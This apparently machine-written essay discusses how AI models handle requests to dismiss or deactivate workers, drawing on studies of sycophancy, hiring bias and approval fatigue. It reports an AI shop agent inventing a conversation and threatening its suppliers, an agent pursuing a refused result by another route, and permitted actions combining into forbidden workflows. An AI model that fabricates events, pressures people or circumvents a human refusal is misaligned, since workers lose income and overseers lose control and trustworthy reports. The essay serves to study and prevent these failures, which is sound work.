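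A manager's opinion may have a larger effect. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five assistants judged the same text more favourably when the user claimed to like it and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it. Those assistants are now old, and they were judging arguments and poems rather than people. Still, a manager who writes "I'm sure this courier is renting out his account, please check" has given the assistant a conclusion along with the file, and may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion. A platform could easily measure the effect by submitting the same 200 closed cases twice, once with a neutral request and once with an accusing one.

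### Does it treat groups differently?

Studies of hiring have found bias in both directions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that match CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested newer chat models, which favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models Rozado tested also preferred women, in about 57% of pairs.

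Karvonen and Marks found that, in a simple set-up, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10%, the bias returned, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. A platform that tests its assistant only on simple examples could therefore find no bias in an assistant that discriminates in use. The researchers had more success altering the model's internal representations of race and gender, which brought the differences below 2.5%. This requires access to the model's weights, which a business renting a model online doesn't have.

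These results don't carry over easily to dismissals. A model that favours women when choosing whom to interview won't necessarily be lenient with them when it reads a complaint. A personnel file also contains years of other people's judgements, so an assistant with no bias of its own can still pass on the prejudice of customers who rated a driver badly. Experiments with invented CVs leave out those judgements, and few researchers have had access to real dismissals, where they could check whether the accusations were true.

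### Agents that have managed people

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and paid Andon Labs staff by the hour to fill the shelves.

On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The next day it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

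Nobody lost any work, and much better models have appeared since, but the threat is a small example of a failure that older software did not have. Uber's fraud system could misinterpret two logins that had really happened, whereas Claudius threatened to replace its suppliers because they disputed an event it had made up. A reviewer who read only Claudius's account might have believed it, but could have discovered the error by asking for the original message from Sarah, which didn't exist.

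Andon Labs went further in April 2026, when it opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs remained the legal employer and guaranteed the staff's pay, so that nobody's livelihood would depend on the agent's judgement alone.

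## How an assistant should handle a request to dismiss or deactivate someone

In August 2026 Luna, Andon Labs' AI shop manager, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written the attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, Luna had advised telling the employee in a conversation, which a human would have to conduct.

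The employee had received warnings, and lateness is easy to check, so this process was better than the one Amazon gave Stephen Normandin. But an employer rarely asks whether someone is still a good fit unless it already has doubts, so Luna's agreement added little to the attendance record.

### Four steps

An assistant could handle such requests like this:

1. Identify the act: drafting, analysing, recommending, executing or running a standing rule.
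2. Ask who decided, and on what evidence.
3. Check whether the worker could recover from a mistake, how many people the act reaches, and whether they have had notice and a way to answer.
4. Proceed, proceed with a stated concern, prepare the action and hold it for a named person, or decline.

The act comes first because the assistant's responsibility depends on it.

| Act | Example | What can go wrong |
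|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writing a letter for a decision someone has made | The letter gives reasons nobody established |
| Analysing | Comparing failed deliveries by address | The figures leave out the cause |
| Recommending | Naming the worker who should go | The manager adopts the answer unchecked |
| Executing | Closing an account | The worker loses income at once |
| Running a standing rule | Closing every account rated below 85% | Nobody looks at any individual case |

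*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says it is generally worse to cause harm directly than to help someone who then freely chooses to cause it. By that reasoning, an assistant needs more assurance before closing a worker's account than before drafting a dismissal letter, which the manager can still decide not to send. It needs the most assurance before setting up a standing rule that deactivates people automatically, because the rule will remove people whose circumstances nobody has considered.

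An assistant can also cause someone's removal without closing the account directly. Suppose a platform forbids it to deactivate drivers but lets it mark licences as unverified, and another program removes unverified drivers every night. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time cannot catch this kind of problem. The assistant has to work out what will happen to the driver, as well as whether it may change the licence field.

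The assistant can ask who made the decision, to find out whether a person decided to dismiss the worker or software only flagged them. If a manager writes "the system caught him", perhaps no person has decided anything. The assistant has good reason to defer to someone who has heard the worker's side, but much less reason to defer to another program's score.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Undoing a dismissal or deactivation should mean restoring the worker's position, not just reopening the account. The worker's reply needs a separate check because it is often the evidence missing from the file.

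| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Someone with authority decided after hearing the worker |
| Proceed with a stated concern | The same, but the file contains something that person may have missed |
| Prepare and hold | Nobody has decided the individual case, or the worker has had no chance to reply |
| Decline | The act is unlawful or needs a false statement, or the manager insists on a final removal without a decision on the individual case |

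If the assistant holds an action for confirmation, its request must give the person enough information to decide whether to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents handling people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. A prompt such as "Approve batch 17?" has the same fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the person a plain-language summary of the action, an indication of how reversible it is, the reasons for it and an option to change it. If nobody answers, the agent should pause.

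When a person refuses an assistant's request, the assistant should not pursue the same result by another method. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests and watched it carry on another way. If a manager refuses to deactivate a courier, the assistant shouldn't cut the courier's shifts instead.

Instructions alone won't make a model follow these steps every time. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested 18 models by having them choose job interview questions from a bank of 200, including some that US law forbids. Over about 100,000 trials, the models mostly avoided unlawful questions under little pressure but chose many more under higher pressure. Telling them to obey the law helped but didn't solve the problem. The study covered hiring, but a manager who has to cut staff by Friday also puts pressure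 on a model. A platform should therefore build the key check into its software, for example by making the tool that closes accounts reject any request that doesn't name the person who decided the case.

The assistant should raise its doubts before it starts. If it blocks an employee's key card and stops their pay, then hesitates over the dismissal letter, it leaves them locked out and unpaid without formal notice. But if it is deactivating hundreds of separate accounts, it should stop as soon as it finds a mistake, because the remaining workers are better off with their accounts open.

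### A dismissal letter after a hearing

If a manager asks for a letter dismissing a warehouse worker for theft, and attaches the record of a hearing at which the worker answered the accusation, the assistant should write the letter. Askell and colleagues count needless questions and unrequested moralising as faults, and a lecture on the seriousness of dismissal would be useless and annoying.

The assistant can still help by limiting the letter to the panel's findings. It might reply, "This letter gives the panel's two findings and leaves out the lateness in your notes, which the panel did not consider. Your procedure allows ten working days to appeal, so if she receives the letter on Monday 7 December, her deadline is 21 December."

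If the file also contains a receipt that seems to clear her but does not appear in the hearing record, the assistant should point this out above the letter. If the manager wants to give "redundancy" as the reason, the assistant should decline to write that, because it is false, and offer an accurate version.

### "Deactivate every courier scoring below 0.7"

A request to deactivate every courier who scores below 0.7 contains a rule but no decision about any individual courier. The rule is also ambiguous, because low scorers are the least reliable couriers if the score measures reliability, but the least suspicious if it measures fraud. The assistant should hold off on deactivating anyone, find out what the score measures and count the accounts the rule would affect.

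If the score measures reliability, the assistant could reply: "This would remove 340 couriers. I have not closed any accounts. Sixty-two of them have made fewer than 20 deliveries, so their scores mean little, and 48 work from one depot where all the scores fell in the same week. Has anyone reviewed these cases? I can send each courier the evidence and a date to reply by, and prepare the files for whoever will decide. If any of them may be dangerous, could you tell me which, so we can deal with those first?"

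If the score is wrong as often as the face check on the invented platform, about 173 of the 340 people have done nothing to deserve removal. Reviewing every case for ten minutes would take 57 hours, so the manager may prefer to check a random sample of 30. That is a good way to discover a bad rule, but it can't show that a rule is safe, because even if all 30 removals turn out to be justified, the other 310 could plausibly include about 30 mistakes.

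### "Here are the performance data, whom should I fire?"

The manager wants a recommendation, but a table of output doesn't contain enough evidence for one. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its answer works more like a policy than a single choice. If 1,000 managers send annual totals and the assistant names whoever comes last, it will name people at many companies who came last because they took leave.

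The assistant should analyse the data but not yet name anyone to dismiss: "These figures aren't enough to decide who should lose their job. Dana has the lowest total, 620 cases, compared with an average of 1,040 for people who worked all year. But she worked only 31 weeks, and her rate of 20 cases a week is exactly average. Tom's output halved in March, and the table doesn't show why. Is the problem poor work, or do you need to cut a post?"

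If the problem is poor work, the assistant can help the manager prepare for a conversation with Tom. If the company must cut a job, the assistant can help choose criteria before anyone looks at names. The assistant should not refuse every request to dismiss someone. An owner who has warned Tom twice, heard his explanation and supplied the full record can reasonably ask for an opinion, and the assistant can give one for a qualified person to check.

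### A credible report of assault

At 11:40 p.m. a passenger reports that her driver has just assaulted her. The trip record shows that they were in the same car at that time, and he has accepted another trip. The platform needs to suspend him within minutes but has no reason to end his contract tonight. Suppose again that a guilty driver who keeps working causes $1,000 of expected harm a day, and that an innocent driver who is suspended loses $150 a day. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the report is true exceeds 13%.

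In the European Union, the law will usually require a person to decide on a suspension, so the assistant should call whoever is on duty: "I need you to decide now whether to suspend a driver. A passenger reports an assault on a trip that ended at 11:31, and the trip record matches her account. His next pickup is in six minutes. If you confirm, I will reassign that trip, block his account and preserve the trip data and messages. I will tell him that he cannot work while we examine a complaint about tonight, and I will explain how he can reply. Someone must review the suspension by noon."

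If nobody answers, the assistant should contact a second person. Pausing is normally right, but here it would leave the driver on the road. Where the law allows it, a platform could authorise the assistant in advance to suspend drivers after such reports, provided a person checks each suspension within the hour.

### A deactivated driver who wants to appeal

This time the assistant works for the driver, and the procedure gives it no reason to hesitate. It should start with the deadline and the evidence: "Your appeal is due on Thursday, so I suggest sending it today. In its notice, the platform accuses you of sharing your account because of two logins on 3 November. You bought a new phone the day before, so I built the appeal around the receipt, which you should attach. I left out the claim that nobody has ever complained about you, because you mentioned a complaint in May. I also drafted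 a request for the time, place and device of each login."

If the driver admits that he lent his account to his brother, the assistant shouldn't write a denial for him. It can help him explain what happened and ask for a lighter penalty. It should also tell him to check any legal claims with a union or a lawyer. Anwar relied on mistaken legal arguments from a language model in Australia's Federal Court, and they did not help him.

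The platform may have told its support assistant not to discuss appeals. Askell and colleagues let businesses restrict Claude this way, but want it to always tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Alexandru, the Uber driver in Britain, would have spent less time going in circles on the phone if support had told him this.

### The argument for restraint

The case for holding an action rests on four premises:

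1. Losing the work is a serious loss.
2. Flags are often wrong.
3. The assistant sees only part of the file.
4. Holding the action costs little.

If all four are true, an assistant should wait for a person before it ends someone's work.

The loss is usually serious, as Neddra Lira's case shows, but closing the account of a courier who moved abroad two years ago and has not logged in since does little or no harm.

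Flags vary in reliability. Michigan reversed most of its automated fraud findings, while a flag for an expired licence may almost always be right. But even a 5% error rate across 340 removals would mean that 17 people wrongly lose their work.

The third premise is harder to dispute. Askell and colleagues note that Claude often lacks context, can't always verify what it reads or consult a colleague, and may be the target of deception. An assistant can also lose access to information it was given. OpenAI warns that a ChatGPT conversation may grow too long for the model to process, without the user knowing which parts it can still see. If a courier's explanation was in the missing part, the assistant would judge her without it. But limited knowledge is also a reason not to overrule a manager who knows more, so this premise is a better argument for asking a question than for refusing.

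The fourth premise does most of the work, and it is the one most likely to fail. It also assumes that the person who confirms the action might notice a mistake. Suppose *q* is the probability that the action is wrong, *c* the chance that the person catches the error, and *L* what the worker would lose. Holding is worthwhile if

*q* × *c* × *L* > cost of the delay.

With the invented figures from earlier, an innocent driver loses $13,500 from a final removal and $150 from a day's suspension.

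| Action held for one day | *q* | *c* | *L* | Expected benefit | Expected harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final removal for poor service, careful reviewer | 20% | 80% | $13,500 | $2,160 | $4 |
| The same, hurried reviewer | 20% | 5% | $13,500 | $135 | $4 |
| Suspension after an assault report, careful reviewer | 70% | 80% | $150 | $84 | $300 |

Holding the removal is clearly worthwhile even with $5 added for the reviewer's time, but holding the suspension for a day is not. The fourth premise also fails when an employee is deleting company files, or when a driver's insurance has lapsed and the law forbids another trip. It fails too when the platform has established that a flag was false, because each day it waits to restore the account costs the worker another day's pay. Reinstatement should therefore need fewer approvals than removal.

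### What the objections get right

Employers may object that a lawful dismissal is their decision. They answer for it in court and have to run the business afterwards, and a few AI companies shouldn't be able to impose their own employment rules on every firm that uses their models. If a shop owner in Texas wants to dismiss a worker because the two of them don't get on, the assistant can mention once that a conversation might help, but if the owner has decided, it should write a short, truthful letter without demanding a better reason. The assistant still doesn't have to invent misconduct, and a dismissal based on a fraud score that nobody has read isn't the employer's decision.

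Refusing may also achieve little, because a manager can sort a spreadsheet and run a script that removes the bottom 340 couriers without any checks. The assistant therefore has good reason to hold the action and offer useful help, such as with the notices, instead of only refusing. But the argument that someone else could do it anyway would excuse helping with almost anything. Askell and colleagues observe that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and they want Claude to refuse as one of those others might. An unfair removal is a far smaller wrong than a coup, but removing 340 couriers once took many supervisors, one of whom might have known about the locked gate.

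Good evidence supports the worry that constant confirmation becomes a reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among routine ones, and only 13.6% stopped it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making a case for its own automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, but the decline during a session is hard to dismiss.

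If a manager confirmed the 340 removals one by one, catching 17% of the mistakes in the first 50 and 5% after that, only about 12 of the 173 couriers who shouldn't be on the list would be saved. Assistants should therefore ask rarely, and about something substantial. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask for approval of a plan instead of every step. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, perhaps partly because people have opinions about plans that they don't have about single commands. The manager could approve one plan for the 340 couriers, covering the evidence to send, the time to reply and who decides, and reviewers could then take the cases in small batches.

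An automated check could not simply replace those reviewers. It could detect the danger of deleting a database from the command alone, but the command "close account 4471" is the same whether the courier is guilty or innocent.

Some people would never let an assistant execute a dismissal, and they are right that a worker should hear the news from someone who can answer questions and will take responsibility for it. A fixed rule against it is also easier to check and harder for an insistent manager to argue away. Askell and colleagues think fixed rules are most useful where mistakes are serious or judgement may be unreliable, and the results from Nghiem and colleagues suggest that models' judgement about employment law is unreliable under pressure.

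But once a panel has dismissed a warehouse worker and told her in person, it makes no difference to her whether a clerk or an assistant closes her payroll record. If the rule only makes a person click on whatever the assistant has prepared, it protects nobody. A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit by forbidding an assistant to carry out a final removal unless a named person has decided that worker's case.

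### Why the assistant should object openly

If the manager reads the assistant's concern but still orders it to close all 340 accounts without reviewing any of them, the assistant should decline and say so. It shouldn't pretend that the system is down, report accounts as closed while leaving them open, or secretly warn the couriers. Askell and colleagues want Claude to behave as a "transparent conscientious objector", which may keep its reasons to itself but may not hide that it isn't helping.

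One reason is that the assistant may be wrong. If it secretly warns a driver about a complaint, it may give someone who did assault a passenger time to find her or delete messages. Thousands of copies of the same model could also make the same mistake.

Secret resistance would also hurt innocent workers. If platforms knew that an assistant sometimes protected people out of sympathy, they could no longer trust its report that a courier's photographs matched. If an account stayed open after an order to close it, the platform might suspect the courier of tampering. An open objection leaves a record that a reviewer, a tribunal or the courier's lawyer may later find.

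Being open with the manager will sometimes fail. The manager may ignore the concern and use a script, and an innocent courier will lose her income when a secret warning might have helped her. A human colleague might go to a regulator, and the law sometimes protects people who do. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic steps on its own, and they expect to allow it more independence as ways of checking its judgement improve. A company could already do better by letting the assistant send its concerns to a named compliance officer. The manager would know about this channel in advance, so using it would not be secret.

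The courier may also ask the platform's assistant whether she is about to lose her account. The assistant may have to keep the answer confidential, but it shouldn't tell her everything is fine. It could say it can't discuss decisions about her account, and give her the name and number of someone who can.
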